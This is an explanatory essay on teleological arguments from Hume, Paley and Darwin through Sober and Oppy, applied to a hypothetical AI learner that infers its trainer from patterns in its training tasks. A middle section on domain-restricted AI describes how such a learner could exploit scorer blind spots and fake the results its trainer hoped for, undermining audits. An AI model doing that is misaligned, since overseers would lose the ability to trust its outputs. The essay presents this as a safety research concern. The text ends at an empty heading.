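# Design arguments from natural theology and a learner's inference to its trainer

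## What is a design argument, and how could a learner make one?

In a design argument, someone observes order or fitness in things and infers that a mind intended it. For example, eyes focus light and wings hold birds in the air, so the arguer concludes that someone meant them to. Philosophers also call these arguments teleological, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. They are a large part of natural theology, the attempt to establish God's existence and nature by reason and observation, without revelation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Arguments for God's Existence*, they go back at least to the Greeks and were most influential in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

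Most design arguments have the same basic structure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Design Arguments for the Existence of God* sets out in three premises: the world has some observable feature, that feature is good evidence of design, and the best explanation for its presence is a designer who brought it about on purpose. Few people deny the first premise when the feature is, say, the intricacy of eyes, so the disagreement is mostly about the other two.

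An AI system in training also encounters order. Its tasks may get gradually harder, and its scores may follow a rule that it can work out. The system might infer from this order that someone set the tasks. That conclusion is true, but it is an open question how much of it the system could justify from its own evidence.

Most of the tools for answering this question come from the theological debate, which four authors shaped. Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* appeared in 1779, three years after the Scottish philosopher's death. It contains both a classic statement of the design argument and the classic attack on it. One speaker, Cleanthes, argues that the world resembles a great machine and machines come from minds, so the world probably comes from a mind too. Philo, the sceptic, objects to almost every step. Cleanthes himself accepts only a case that rests on observation. When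 a third speaker, Demea, offers a proof of God from pure reason, Cleanthes rebuts it without waiting for Philo.

Immanuel Kant, writing in Prussia in the 1780s and 1790s, respected the argument but thought it could at most establish an architect who works on existing material, not a creator. The English clergyman William Paley restated the argument in *Natural Theology* (1802), which made the watch and its watchmaker famous. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) then gave a rival explanation of the adaptations Paley had relied on, in which small heritable differences affect survival and the useful ones accumulate over many generations.

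### Three conclusions

The word "God" combines claims that need separate support. One is that a designer exists. Others concern what the designer is like (one or many, skilled or clumsy, limited or not) and what the designer wants.

Hume and Paley both distinguished a designer's existence from its nature. Near the start of Hume's *Dialogues*, the narrator calls God's existence obvious but admits that God's nature, attributes, decrees and plan are obscure. Paley, in *Natural Theology*, spends most of the first twenty-two chapters on subjects such as muscles, insects, plants and planets, and only then gives separate chapters to the Deity's personality, natural attributes, unity and goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the move from "a designer" to "God" as a separable second step.

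Conclusions about a designer need to be kept apart because evidence for one can be worthless for another. Philo points out that many people join in building a house or a ship, and asks why several gods could not have combined to make a world. Even if the world was designed, his objection leaves the number of designers open. A designer's purposes are even harder to infer. The quality of a lock shows that its maker was skilled, but the same lock would suit a bank vault or a prison cell.

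For a machine, the corresponding conclusions are that it has a trainer, that the trainer is, say, a careful group with a weak grasp of chemistry, and that the trainer wants new medicines. The machine might be well justified in the first conclusion but only guessing at the other two.

### A learner and its training

A learner is a system whose behaviour is shaped by data, tasks and rewards. Most present-day learners consist largely of long lists of numbers called weights. The learner turns a task into an answer by doing arithmetic with these weights, so different weights give different answers. A mechanical procedure called the training process adjusts the weights, usually by some form of gradient descent, and nobody sets them by hand.

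Gradient descent needs a number, called the loss, that measures how bad the learner's answers are. For each weight, the procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a short step in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a learner has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)². At w = 5 the slope of the loss is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure subtracts 0.4 and arrives at 4.6. The next step subtracts 0.32, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Large systems do this with billions of weights at once, using the slope at the current weights and no representation of where the weights will end up.

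A reward is a score for an attempt, and higher is better. Training by reward changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The curriculum is the choice of tasks and their order, which often runs from easy to hard.

The trainer is whoever chooses the data, tasks and rewards. A learner could find good evidence of a training process without finding any of a trainer. For example, if it worked out that something changes it after every low score, it would have discovered a mechanism but would still have to show that somebody set the mechanism up.

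Now take an invented system, the example learner, which no laboratory has built. Its trainer rewards it for solving puzzles about molecules: given the shape of a pocket in a protein, propose a molecule that fits. Its data include no text about people, computers or training. It can observe:

- the contents of the tasks, including which atoms and proteins turn up often and which never do
- the order in which the tasks arrive
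- the reward for each attempt, a number between 0 and 1
- errors, such as a puzzle with an atom missing, or one answer that scores 0.9 on Monday's pass and 0.2 on the next

We also assume that the learner keeps a record of all this and can reason about the record, though real learners vary widely in how well they can do this.

The example learner starts worse off than Cleanthes in one respect. He could point to houses and machines whose makers everybody knew about, but the learner has never encountered anything with a known maker, unless its own answers count. It puts those answers together for a purpose, so it has at least one instance of contrivance to reason from.

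### Systems that know nothing of people

The question matters in practice because some safety researchers have hoped to make powerful AI safer by keeping it from modeling people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest early case for this approach. It uses "human models" to mean models of what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of, as well as models that imitate other parts of human thinking.

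Their leading argument is about audits. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the system has learned what people approve of, its design may look good to the inspectors without being good. If the system knows about transit but nothing about inspectors, a design's looking good is stronger evidence that it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare two students, one who studies the material and one who studies past tests. As scores rise, the second student's results become weaker and weaker evidence of knowledge of the subject.

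They also worried about bugs. A faulty system that understands people can go wrong in worse ways than one that understands only puzzles, and a small change in design could turn a system with accurate models of people into one that manipulates them. They did not present any of this as decisive. They thought engineering work on AI without human models was neglected, and they wanted more of it.

STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, is closer to a training plan. Its trainers would use only abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a system's internal workings, to check that it thinks about nothing else. Both ideas lead to a domain-restricted system, meaning an AI system that knows one technical field and that its makers deliberately keep from modelling humans or itself. One gap in the plan is that a system that considers only its own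 field might still create another system that considers more. Another is that a system that knows nothing about people can't help make other AI serve them.

The argument over restriction has since moved towards oversight. An overseer who looks inside a system may be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones looks much harder. So a blanket ban on modelling people might be enforceable where a ban on manipulating them would not be. But restriction has large drawbacks. Learning to reason from human examples is far easier than learning from scratch, and feedback on how a system reasons, rather than on whether its answers work, reveals a good deal about the people who give it. Restriction also looks less secure as capability grows, since a very capable system with goals of its own would have reason to find out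 what lies outside its field.

Narrowness is still an active research direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limits on generality, autonomy and intelligence as ways to keep systems controllable. Its example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, which is highly capable at predicting the shapes of proteins, lacks autonomy and breadth, and is easy to control.

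Keeping knowledge out can work, up to a point. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards from a language model's training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it the material as models with safeguards added after training. But it could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. For the example learner, the tasks themselves might supply what the filter took out. The experiment only suggests this, because its model received the missing facts in plain text, whereas the example learner would have to work them out from hints. There is also no general account yet of when filtering succeeds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists among the open problems which capabilities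 filtering can remove and how the contents of training data relate to the abilities that emerge.

Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated this difficulty, writing that even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human ..." and that abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them.

The hope behind restriction is that a system given no information about people will not form a model of them, and so cannot tailor its behavior to its auditors. A design argument lets the system infer such a model from the permitted data. Suppose the example learner notices that its puzzles get harder about as fast as it improves, and concludes that something is choosing them based on its progress. It then looks at what is rewarded and finds that certain molecules score well even though, by all the chemistry it knows, they should fit the protein badly. It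 now has a reason to aim for what the scorer rewards instead of what fits the protein. The audit is then no longer independent, even though the data never contained a forbidden document.

How bad this would be depends on what the learner concludes. It could exploit little from knowing only that it has a trainer, but a good deal more from knowing the trainer's blind spots or purposes. If it knew its trainer's purposes, for example, it could fake the results its trainer hoped to see. But a learner that could justify such an inference might never draw it, or might draw it and not act on it.

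### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should move a reasoner between two hypotheses. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the reasoner counts the evidence, and the posterior odds are that ratio afterward. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it gives to the evidence, written P(E | H), and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E). Dividing this equation for one hypothesis by the same equation for the other cancels P(E), so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

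Suppose the example learner's first four puzzles arrive in order of size, smallest molecule first. The two hypotheses are that a trainer arranged them and that they came in random order. Four puzzles of different sizes can arrive in 24 orders, so the probability of this one under random order is 1/24. If a trainer would choose it half the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/24, which is 12. If the learner began by thinking random order six times as probable as a trainer, its prior odds were 1 to 6, and its posterior odds are 12 to 6, or 2 to 1 in favour of a trainer. Considering only these two hypotheses, the probability of a trainer is now two-thirds.

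The result depends heavily on the figure of one half, and to estimate it the learner needs some idea of what trainers tend to do. The result depends just as much on the choice of rival. If the rival is an unplanned process in which molecules grow atom by atom and each becomes a puzzle as it forms, smallest-first order would appear every time. The likelihood under that rival is 1, so the same four puzzles count two to one against a trainer.

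The rule also implies that inputs hide what a trainer is like exactly when they would have been just as probable from a quite different creature living under different physics. The likelihood ratio between human and non-human trainers is then 1, so the learner cannot infer from its inputs that its trainer is human, however clever it is. Useful work rarely meets this condition. Puzzles about proteins from the human body, for example, are far more probable if the trainer has human patients in mind. Even when the condition holds, the inputs can still be evidence of a trainer, as four puzzles in order of size would be more probable if something had arranged them than if their order were random.

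## What kind of inference is Paley's watchmaker argument?

Paley begins *Natural Theology* by imagining a walk across a heath. If his foot struck a stone and someone asked how it got there, he could answer that it might have lain there forever, and nobody could easily prove him wrong. That answer would not work for a watch. Anyone who opens a watch finds that its parts work together to produce a steady motion, and that the motion tells the hour. If the parts had other shapes or were arranged differently, the watch would not run, or its motion would be useless. The materials also suit their purposes. The wheels are brass, which doesn't rust, the springs are steel, which is elastic, and the cover over the face is glass, so the owner can see the time without opening the case. Paley concludes that the watch had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use".

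Paley spends the rest of the first chapter answering objections. One is that we may never have seen anyone make a watch, or known anyone who could. He replies that the same is true of some remains of ancient art, and that hardly anyone knows how craftsmen turn oval frames, yet nobody doubts that the frames have makers. Another is that the watch may sometimes go wrong. He replies that a machine need not be perfect to show what it is for. He adds that even if some parts had no use, or none that anyone could discover, the reasoning about the other parts would still stand.

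Paley also quickly dismisses other explanations of the watch. One is that the matter on that spot had to have some arrangement, and this happened to be it. Another is that a "principle of order" put the parts together, but Paley has never known such a principle to make a watch, and he cannot say what the phrase means apart from a watchmaker's intelligence. He also rejects "laws of metallic nature" as the cause, because he thinks a law is only the way in which some agent acts. In Chapter II, he imagines a watch that produces other watches and argues that it too would need a designer.

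In chapter III, Paley turns to nature and compares the eye with a telescope. He thinks the instruments themselves give us the same proof that the eye was made for seeing as that the telescope was made to help it see. Both bend light to form an image, and both have to suit fixed laws of refraction. Light bends less on entering an eye from water than from air, so a fish needs a rounder lens than a land animal, and it has one. Early telescopes put coloured fringes around their images until opticians combined lenses of different materials. Paley says they took the idea from the eye, and he asks how the eye could contain the remedy without a purpose when the optician needed a purpose to copy it.

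Philosophers still disagree about what kind of inference this is. The question matters because Hume's objections, published twenty-three years earlier, damage some versions of the argument much more than others.

### An argument from likeness

On the most familiar reading, Paley argues by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general schema for such arguments, which for the eye comes to this:

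1. Eyes resemble watches and telescopes in having parts that work together towards an end.
2. Watches and telescopes have such parts because someone designed them.
3. Like effects usually have like causes.
4. So someone probably designed eyes.

Cleanthes argues this way about the whole world in Part II of the *Dialogues*. Philo answers that an analogy is only as strong as the resemblance behind it. Once we have found that blood circulates in some people, we have no doubt that it circulates in others. If we had seen it circulate only in frogs and fishes, we could presume, fairly strongly, that it does so in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and those who made it turned out to be wrong. When we see a house, we are certain that it had a builder because we have seen builders make houses. The universe is so unlike a house that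 Philo allows only a guess at a similar cause.

Cleanthes thinks this goes too far. The steps of a staircase suit human legs, so someone obviously contrived them for climbing. Legs suit walking and climbing in much the same way. He admits that the inference to a contriver is less certain for legs, but he won't call it a guess.

Philo's other main objection is that there is only one universe. To infer a cause from experience, we need to have repeatedly seen that kind of cause with that kind of effect. We have watched people build ships and cities, but nobody has watched the origin of a world. Cleanthes retorts that one could attack Copernicus the same way, by asking whether anyone has seen other earths move. Philo answers that we have, since the moon is another earth that we can see turning, Venus is another, and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn circle their planets as the planets circle the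 sun. So Philo, Hume's sceptic, allows conclusions about a case nobody has observed, provided we have observed similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows even broader inferences, pointing out that Newton extended gravity to all matter everywhere from a few observations in one small region.

The objection from weak resemblance seriously damages this version of Paley's argument, because eyes grow, repair themselves and belong to animals that reproduce, and none of this is true of watches. The objection from the single universe mostly does not apply to him, because he reasons about eyes, and there are many of those. A related difficulty is that nobody has ever seen a designer produce an eye, and everyone who has watched one form has watched it grow.

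The example learner would be in a worse position than Paley. The only designed things it knows are its own answers, and a proposed molecule is not much like a series of puzzles. By Philo's standard, inferring that the puzzles were designed because the molecule was would be a weak analogy, closer to inferring that sap circulates in plants because blood circulates in animals than to inferring that blood circulates in humans because it does in frogs.

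### A deduction from marks of design

Oppy (2002), in *Paley's Argument For Design*, rejects the analogical reading. Paley never tries to persuade anyone that watches have makers, which nobody doubts. He uses the watch to find out what makes the inference to a maker inevitable, and decides that it is function, together with materials that suit the function. In outline, Oppy's reconstruction runs:

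1. In some cases, the presence of function and of materials suited to it makes it inevitable that we infer an intelligent designer.
2. So function and suitable materials always guarantee that a designer played a part.
3. The natural world contains function and suitable materials.
4. So the natural world is the product of intelligent design.

On this reading, the watch illustrates a rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also holds, and the eye is a separate application of that rule. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how much an eye resembles a watch, or on how many universes there are. The encyclopedia reports a suggestion that Paley knew of Hume's attack and built the argument to avoid it.

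Another of Philo's remarks still applies, though. He says that order is evidence of design only so far as experience has shown that order comes from design. Before we consult experience, matter might contain a source of order within itself just as easily as mind might. We know from experience that pieces of steel thrown together never form a watch, while ideas in a mind do form the plan of one. But that experience is of watches, and the rule in Oppy's second step covers everything that has a function. If the support for the rule comes from human artefacts, the argument must still extend from artefacts to organisms, and the question of how closely they resemble each other returns.

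One reply is that we recognise some marks of mind without induction. Anyone who reads the Gettysburg Address can tell that a mind composed it, whatever other texts they have seen. That is plausible for a text, but we have found nothing like an engraved sentence in nature. Complexity alone is a poor sign of mind. The exact arrangement of pine needles on a forest floor is very complex, but nobody takes it as a sign of intention.

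Oppy's own objection is that Paley picked out the wrong feature of the watch. Suppose a computer's processor had fallen through a wormhole onto the heath. Oppy has no doubt that Paley would have seen that someone designed it, although he could not have guessed what it or almost any of its parts did. Now suppose Paley had found a rabbit's heart. With a little background knowledge, he could have named its function and explained how its materials suit that function, but he would not have had to infer a designer. A known function is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the inference. Oppy thinks the inference depends instead on what we know about origins. We know that brass and cogwheels do not occur in nature and that clear glass comes from factories, but we have no comparable knowledge that hearts come from workshops.

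Some psychological evidence supports Oppy. *Paley's iPod* (De Cruz and De Smedt 2010) describes an experiment in which adults saw objects such as a piece of cloth with holes at regular intervals. Some were told that the cloth had caught in a machine by accident, and others that a person had carefully cut the holes with scissors. The second group was more likely to call it a belt, even though the holes were equally regular in both cases. But De Cruz and De Smedt are less sure than Oppy about strange devices. They suspect that an iPod would have puzzled Paley, and note that unfamiliar artefacts have led people to credit ancestors or extraterrestrials. All this evidence concerns how people do judge, however, and they might be judging badly.

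Schupbach (2005) replied that Oppy had misread Paley and that the argument is an inference to the best explanation. In *Paley's Argument Revisited*, Oppy granted that it is at best unclear whether the argument is deductive, but insisted that this makes no difference to his objections. That seems right for the point about origins, because someone who doesn't know what can arise unaided is in no position to apply a rule about design or to say which explanation is best.

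The example learner is in this situation. It has no equivalent of knowing that brass comes from foundries, because it has never learned what kinds of puzzles occur when nobody arranges them.

### The best available explanation

An inference to the best explanation starts with a set of candidate explanations and prefers whichever accounts for the evidence best. De Cruz and De Smedt take this to be the structure of Paley's argument, alongside an analogy that helps us to think about an unfamiliar subject. For the eye it would go:

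1. The parts of an eye fit one another and the laws of light, and as a result the animal sees.
2. A designer who wanted animals to see would explain this well.
3. Chance, a principle of order and the laws of matter would explain it less well.
4. So the design hypothesis is closer to the truth than those rivals are.

This reading fits the later part of Paley's first chapter well, where he rejects one rival account of the watch after another. De Cruz and De Smedt think that the argument, read this way, also avoids Hume's objections, since it doesn't generalise from artefacts to everything that resembles them. An eye and a telescope could differ in every other way and still both need explaining. A single case isn't a problem in principle either, since detectives explain murders that happened only once.

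Philo objects that we have seen only a very small part of nature, very imperfectly and for a very short time. His objection still applies, because we need to know what matter can do before we can say that it is unlikely to arrange itself into an eye. The objection no longer rules out the inference, but it should lower our confidence in the premise that compares the rival explanations.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the best explanation in a set may be far from the truth if the set leaves out the right one, and Paley's left out natural selection. Scholars disagree about whether design was even the best explanation available before 1859. Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Elliott Sober both think that atheists lacked a serious alternative until Darwin. In *Hume and the Argument for Biological Design*, Oppy argues instead that the physics of the time left several explanations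 about as good as design and no obvious way to choose between them. He adds that we often can't guess what form a good explanation will take until we have it.

That remark would be a bigger problem for a learner than it was for Paley, who could draw on other people's ideas. The example learner has to think up all the candidate explanations itself, and it knows only chemistry and its own record. It could easily settle on a trainer because it hadn't thought of a better explanation.

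### Would a designer make an eye?

Sober's own reconstruction, in *The Design Argument* (2004), asks for less than any of these. It compares two likelihoods:

1. If chance alone had been at work, eyes with their actual features would be extremely improbable.
2. If a designer had been at work, they would be much more probable.
3. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable.
4. So eyes favour a designer over chance.

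The argument does not establish whether a designer exists, because it leaves out the prior probability that one does. Evidence can favour a hypothesis by a million to one and still leave it improbable if its prior probability was low enough. This weaker conclusion requires neither a general resemblance between eyes and telescopes nor a sample of universes, so Sober holds that Hume's two objections do not apply to it.

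He thinks it fails for another reason, which is that the probability of an eye given a designer has no value until we assume something about the designer. A designer who wants animals to see, understands optics and can shape living tissue would very probably make eyes, but one who wants them to find their way by smell very probably wouldn't. The claim that there is a designer is compatible with both, so it predicts nothing without auxiliary assumptions, which are extra claims about the designer's goals and abilities.

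Paley's defender could assume a designer who wanted eyes exactly like ours and had the power to make them. That would raise the likelihood to 1, but a similar assumption would do the same for any observation, and supporters of chance could likewise assume a chance process that was bound to produce eyes. Sober therefore requires independent support for the auxiliary assumptions, meaning support that doesn't already take the eye to be designed. We have such support for the watch, since we know what people want and what their tools can do, but not for a designer of eyes. Hume's objection from the single case applies to these assumptions too, since we would have some idea of what world-makers tend to make if we had watched a number of them at work.

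Lydia McGrew replied in *Testability, Likelihoods, and Design* (2004) that a likelihood argument for design doesn't need independent evidence about the particular designer's motives and abilities. If you come home to find all your chairs balanced in a tower, you are right to think somebody did it, even if you have no idea who or why. Sober's natural answer is that you know a good deal about people in general, including that they have hands and play pranks.

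Boudry and Leuridan take a middle position in *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011). They agree with Sober that the biological design argument fails, but they think his restriction on auxiliary assumptions would also rule out everyday reasoning that is clearly valid. In their view, the argument can be tested and does badly, because it conflicts with the evidence and doesn't unify it. A hypothesis unifies the evidence when a few assumptions account for many facts, whereas a designer with a separate wish for every species requires a new assumption for each fact. Lutz's *On Likelihoodism and Intelligent Design* (2011) goes further against Sober, arguing that the case for untestability rests on a contentious hidden premise and fails by likelihoodism's own standards.

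A little algebra shows where the disagreement lies. Write D for the hypothesis of a designer and g for a possible set of goals and abilities. Then

P(eye | D) = the sum, over every g, of P(eye | D and g) × P(g | D)

Suppose a designer could have any of a thousand equally probable sets of goals, and only one of them leads to eyes, with certainty. The probability of eyes given a designer is then 1/1000. If chance would produce an eye once in a trillion tries, the eye favours the designer over chance by a billion to one, even though we know almost nothing about the designer's goals. If a rival hypothesis gives eyes a probability of one half, the eye favours the rival by 500 to one. So we may not need to know the designer's goals, but we do need a probability distribution over them, P(g | D). Sober objects that we have no justification for any particular distribution. His critics can answer that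 almost any distribution will favour the designer if the rival makes eyes improbable enough.

### Makers with unknown aims

In *Recognizing Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about AI and rationality, imagines someone landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming machine. Large currents run through cables of flexible superconductor, and dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn. The visitor can't even guess what the machine is for, but recognises it as the work of an intelligence. Yudkowsky asks how that is possible, because if intelligence means skill at hitting a target, it is odd that we could recognise it without knowing the target.

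He answers that makers with very different ends face the same smaller problems. Almost anyone who builds a machine needs parts that keep their shape, and hard metal does. Gears carry force from one place to another, which is useful whatever the force is for. Most random shapes turning against each other would jam or fly apart, so even without knowing the machine's purpose, the visitor can see that gears that mesh solve a problem.

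This answers part of Sober's objection, because it puts some limits on what a designer would make without naming the designer's goals. But it still relies on an auxiliary assumption, which Yudkowsky acknowledges, that the maker's goals are fairly stable. If they changed at random from moment to moment, the maker would be as likely to produce a heap of dust as a gearbox, and the visitor would have nothing to recognise.

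Readers objected almost at once that Yudkowsky was close to restating the watchmaker argument. Another reader defended him, saying that Paley's mistake was concluding that the maker was God, and that an alien maker is a very different hypothesis because we already know the universe can produce intelligence. This is a good reply about priors, but it doesn't help with likelihoods, because evolution solves problems too. One reader observed that Yudkowsky's method seemed to detect optimisation in general, not necessarily intelligence. Another brought up bombs, which are machines meant to fly apart, so judging gears to be well designed because they stay together already involves a guess about what they are for.

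The comparison with Paley is fair up to a point. Paley allowed that some parts of the watch might have no known use, but, as Oppy notes, he never said that his inference would hold if we knew the use of none of them. Yudkowsky's inference doesn't require knowing the purpose of the whole, though the parts must be recognisable as solutions. The objection about evolution has also become stronger, because we now know that some cogwheels grow in animals. In 2013 the zoologists Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton described meshing gears in the hind legs of young planthoppers, which keep the two legs in time when the insect jumps. A solved problem is good evidence that something has been selecting solutions, but it takes further evidence to show that a mind did the selecting.

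Trainers with different goals also share some sub-problems. For example, it often helps to give easy tasks before hard ones, whatever the trainer wants the learner to become. A learner that noticed this order might therefore recognise it as a solution to a teaching problem without having any idea what the training was for.

### Ten tasks in order of difficulty

Suppose that the example learner receives ten tasks in exact order of difficulty, easiest first. It measures difficulty by how many attempts it needs to get a good score, and no two tasks tie. A random ordering would produce this sequence with a probability of 1 in 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1). If a trainer would order tasks this way 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 × 3,628,800, or 1,088,640, so the evidence favours a trainer over random order by about a million to one.

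The 30% is an auxiliary assumption, but the exact figure hardly matters when the alternative is random order. If trainers used this order only once in 10,000 times, the evidence would still favour a trainer by about 363 to one. The learner might have been equally struck by some other pattern, such as hardest first, but even if twenty orders would have impressed it as much, the chance of getting one of them at random is only 1 in 181,440.

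A third hypothesis is that the tasks come from a store that releases them shortest first, and that nobody chose this order for the learner's benefit. If longer tasks are always harder, the store was certain to produce what the learner saw. The store hypothesis therefore has a likelihood of 1 and the trainer hypothesis 0.3, so the evidence favours the store over the trainer by 10 to 3.

To see what this does to the learner's beliefs, suppose it starts out 90% confident in random order, with 9% on the store and 1% on a trainer:

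| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of this order | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90% | 1 in 3,628,800 | under 0.001% |
| Store that sorts by length | 9% | 1 | 96.8% |
| Trainer who chose the order | 1% | 0.3 | 3.2% |

The evidence favours a trainer over random order by a million to one, but it raises the probability of a trainer only from 1% to about 3%. The ratio is so large because random order predicts what happened very badly, and this raises the probability of every hypothesis that does predict the order. Most of the increase goes to the store, which was more probable than a trainer to begin with and predicts the order better. A learner that compared only a trainer with random order would have become almost certain of a trainer, even with correct arithmetic.

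Paley made the same kind of comparison when he set the watchmaker against loose matter that happened to fall into the shape of a watch. The rival to look for is the least purposeful process that would still produce the evidence, and chance is seldom that process. For the learner, the sensible next step is to find tasks that the store and the trainer would send in a different order. For example, a store that sorts by length would send a short but hard task early, while a trainer who cares about difficulty would hold it back. If the next ten tasks include several like this and all ten still arrive in order of difficulty, the learner can rule out the length-sorting store. It then has to ask whether anything else without a purpose could sort tasks by difficulty.

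## How can apparent design arise without a designer?

In Parts VI to VIII of the *Dialogues*, Philo suggests several ways order could arise without a planner. He doesn't commit to any of them. He wants to show that Cleanthes has no better evidence for design than there is for these alternatives. One of them, though, comes fairly close to the explanation biologists now accept.

### Growth, generation and shuffled matter

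Philo first says that the world looks much like an animal. Matter circulates through it, it repairs its own wear, and each part works to preserve both itself and the whole. Many ancient thinkers therefore thought of the world as God's body and God as its soul. Cleanthes answers that the world has no sense organs and no seat of thought, so it looks more like a plant.

In Part VII Philo turns this reply against Cleanthes, whose own rule is that like effects have like causes. Plants and animals come from seeds and eggs, so if the world resembles a plant more than a watch or a knitting loom, it probably grew. Philo suggests that a comet might be the seed of a world, ripening as it passes from star to star. Demea calls this wild and arbitrary. Philo agrees, because he has said all along that we have no data for a theory of how worlds begin. He still gives one argument for preferring growth to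 design, because we see reproduction give rise to reasoning creatures every day but have never seen reason give rise to reproduction.

Demea objects that a world able to sow other worlds would be even better evidence of design, because he does not see how something could give order without perceiving it. Philo replies that this happens all around us. A tree gives order to the trees that spring from it, and a bird to its nest, without knowing that order. He adds that to insist that all this order ultimately comes from design is to assume what is in dispute.

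Part VIII of Hume's *Dialogues* revives an idea of the ancient Epicureans. If a finite amount of matter is always in motion and time is endless, the particles will fall into one arrangement after another. Almost every arrangement will break up at once, but eventually the particles will fall into one whose parts happen to sustain it. Anyone who looked around afterwards would find self-maintaining forms that seemed designed. Philo argues that an animal could not survive unless its parts suited one another. Animals with ill-adjusted parts would have died, so we should not be surprised that the ones we meet have well-adjusted parts.

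Cleanthes replies that people have much more than they need to survive. They could have survived with one eye and one ear, and without horses, camels or the magnetic compass. Hume leaves this objection unanswered, and Philo admits that his hypothesis is incomplete.

Oppy notes that Philo's finite stock of particles also conflicted with the Newtonian cosmology of the time, in which space and the number of stars were both infinite. But an improbable arrangement would turn up somewhere among infinitely many solar systems, just as it would over endless time. Oppy adds that before 1859 a follower of Hume could instead have traced the order in the world back to earlier order, without end, or accepted it as a fluke. To defend the fluke, he imagines 10^20 people who each roll a hundred-sided die once and all get 17. If they have thoroughly ruled out loaded dice and collusion, he thinks they should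 conclude that it was luck. That may be right, but very few reasoners, and certainly not the example learner, can rule out so much.

The deeper trouble with Philo's shuffling is that it doesn't build on earlier attempts. When a form fails, its matter usually falls back into disorder and the next attempt starts from nothing, so a whole animal has to come together in a single shuffle. Philo comes closer to what he needed in Part V, where he says that we admire the carpenter who built a fine ship, and then find "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved over many ages by trial and error. Each shipwright started from the best ships so far. But Philo is talking about the makers of worlds, who might have botched many before this one, and he doesn't apply the idea to animals.

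### Paley's self-reproducing watch

In the second chapter of *Natural Theology*, Paley argues that reproduction does not remove the need for a designer. Suppose the person who found the watch on the heath discovers that it can make another watch like itself, perhaps with a mould or a set of lathes and files inside it. Paley thinks the finder would admire the contrivance even more. The old watch made the new one only in the sense that a stream of water grinds corn. The stream turns the mill wheel, but nobody supposes that it built the mill. Likewise, the old watch carries out the operations that produce the new one, but it does not explain why the new one's parts suit their use.

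Paley argues that a mechanism for producing watches only postpones the need for a maker, even if each watch came from an older one, and so on forever. Every watch in the series has the same arrangement of parts, which still needs explaining, so going back a thousand watches brings us no nearer to an explanation. He compares the series to a hanging chain, which cannot support itself however many links we add.

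This is a good argument about watches that copy themselves exactly, since exact copying passes on an arrangement without improving it. But suppose the copies differ slightly, and the watches that keep better time make more copies. After many generations, there could be a watch whose parts suit their use better than those of any earlier watch. Its usefulness would then have come from the process of production, which Paley said could not happen. His argument would still apply to the first watch in the series if it was already complicated.

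An AI system trained by software that an earlier AI system wrote would be much like the second watch. If it traced its training back one step, it would find a cause that was itself the product of training, and it would still not know whether the chain began with a person.

### Darwin's mechanism

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described a process that supplies what Philo's shuffled matter and Paley's watch both lack. In outline:

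1. Individuals of the same species differ in small ways.
2. Offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences.
3. More individuals are born than can live to breed.
4. Some differences help their owners to survive and reproduce, so those differences become more common.
5. New differences then arise among the offspring, which start from whatever the previous generation kept.

The fifth step makes selection cumulative. A single round of selection can only pick the best of what chance has already produced, but when each round builds on the last, chance has to produce only one small improvement at a time.

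In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins illustrated the difference between chance and cumulative selection with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. A computer that tried a billion random strings a second would take around 4 × 10^23 years on average to hit the right one. Dawkins's program started from a random string and copied it many times with occasional errors. It then picked the copy most like the target, however slight the likeness, and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the phrase in 43 generations, and two further runs took 64 and 41.

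A simplified version shows where the saving comes from. Start with all 28 characters wrong. At each try, change one character, chosen at random, to a different random character, and keep the change only if it produces a match. When k characters are still wrong, a try succeeds with probability k/28 × 1/26, or k/728, so the average wait is 728/k tries. The total is

728 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,860 tries

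Cumulative selection is faster than pure chance because the characters can come out right separately, so their waiting times add up. Under pure chance, every character must be right at once, which multiplies the improbabilities.

The obvious flaw in the illustration is that the program compared every string with a finished phrase that Dawkins had typed in. He pointed this out himself, and said that evolution has no such distant target. The illustration also depends on partial credit. If only the complete phrase scored anything, a string with 27 correct characters would score no better than gibberish, and the program could find the phrase only by chance. Defenders of "irreducible complexity" think that some biological structures similarly have no useful halfway stage. A trainer faces a milder form of the same difficulty. If the example learner got a reward of 1 for a perfect molecule and 0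 for everything else, and never produced a perfect one, the rewards would give the training process no basis for favoring one attempt over another.

### Eyes and logic functions

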